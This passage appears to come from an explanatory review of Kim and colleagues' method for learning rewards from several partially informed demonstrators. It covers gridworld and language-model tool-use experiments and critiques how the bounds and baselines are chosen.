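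The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 one-way portals that worked as shortcuts. Demonstrators took the best route using only the portals they knew about. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all and was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The learner saw 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random maps.

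The scores are the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal only | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal only | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

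The third row is the interesting one because no demonstrator there was close to optimal. It is good evidence that the method can combine specialists in a way that maximum entropy, which pools their data, does not. They left out the ranking baseline, saying it did worse than both methods and needs a strict order that these demonstrators don't have, but they give no scores for it.

The measure has a weakness, though, because a flat reward would score a perfect 0 and a nearly flat one would also score well. Selecting for rewards that separate the demonstrators from the baseline works against flat ones, so the low scores are still informative. But showing an actual gain over the demonstrators would require the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward, which Kim and colleagues didn't report.

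The second experiment fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above an otherwise correct one with one tool name swapped at random.

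The feasible-set method won 63.7% of these comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, averaging 70.2%. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, which was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. On any line of an answer, one of the five demonstrators names the right tool and the other four write "unknown". Subtracting the baseline leaves credit for the right tool and a penalty for "unknown", so the designers in effect told the learner what a mistake looks like, which real demonstrators don't do.

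### Choosing the bound and the baseline

In both experiments, Kim and colleagues set the bound to 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one who knew all 20 portals. They acknowledge that the true bounds may be unknown in practice, and then treat them as hyperparameters that the designer adjusts by trial.

Suppose the baseline for the driver with the 60/30/10 log takes each route equally often. The learner picks the reward that puts the driver furthest ahead of the baseline without exceeding the bound.

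| Declared bound | Inferred reward for A, B, C | Predicted gain from always taking A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.57, 0.43, 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |

The log is the same in every row. Up to 0.4, the predicted gain simply equals the number that the designer typed in.

The baseline determines which route the learner recommends. Suppose the firm instead knows that a previous driver, who took A every day, did worse than this one. With the previous driver as the baseline and a bound of 0.1, the inferred rewards are 0.22 for A and 0.39 for each of B and C. The learner now avoids A and again predicts a gain of 0.1. With the uniform baseline, the method assumes that the driver beats random play, as D-REX does, and habits cause the same problem.

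A bound that is too low excludes the true reward. If the designer wrongly declares driver 2 optimal at the junctions, his bound implies that the first shortcut, which he never takes, is worth nothing. The learner then has no reason to take both shortcuts and misses the 4 points it could have gained over him. A small positive bound does less damage in principle, because a scaled-down copy of the true reward still satisfies it. In practice, the differences between actions may then be so small that errors in the fit hide them.

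A bound that is too high stops the specialists from correcting each other. Kim and colleagues' normalization limits the total reward. Suppose it limits the two shortcuts to 8 points combined. With bounds of 4, the reward that gives the drivers the largest average lead over someone who takes neither shortcut is 4 points for each. With bounds of 8, a reward of 8 for the first shortcut and 0 for the second gives the same average lead. A learner that chooses this reward has no reason to take the second shortcut, although driver 2 took it on every trip.

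Kim and colleagues advise starting with mild bounds and tightening them gradually while watching the penalties for violated constraints and the performance on validation data. The penalties reveal when the bounds are too tight for any reward to fit, but not when they are too loose. Validation performance could reveal loose bounds if the designer can score behaviour that the demonstrators didn't produce. This was easy in the tool-use task because the researchers had written the correct answers. A firm that has only its drivers' logs would need another way to score such behaviour.
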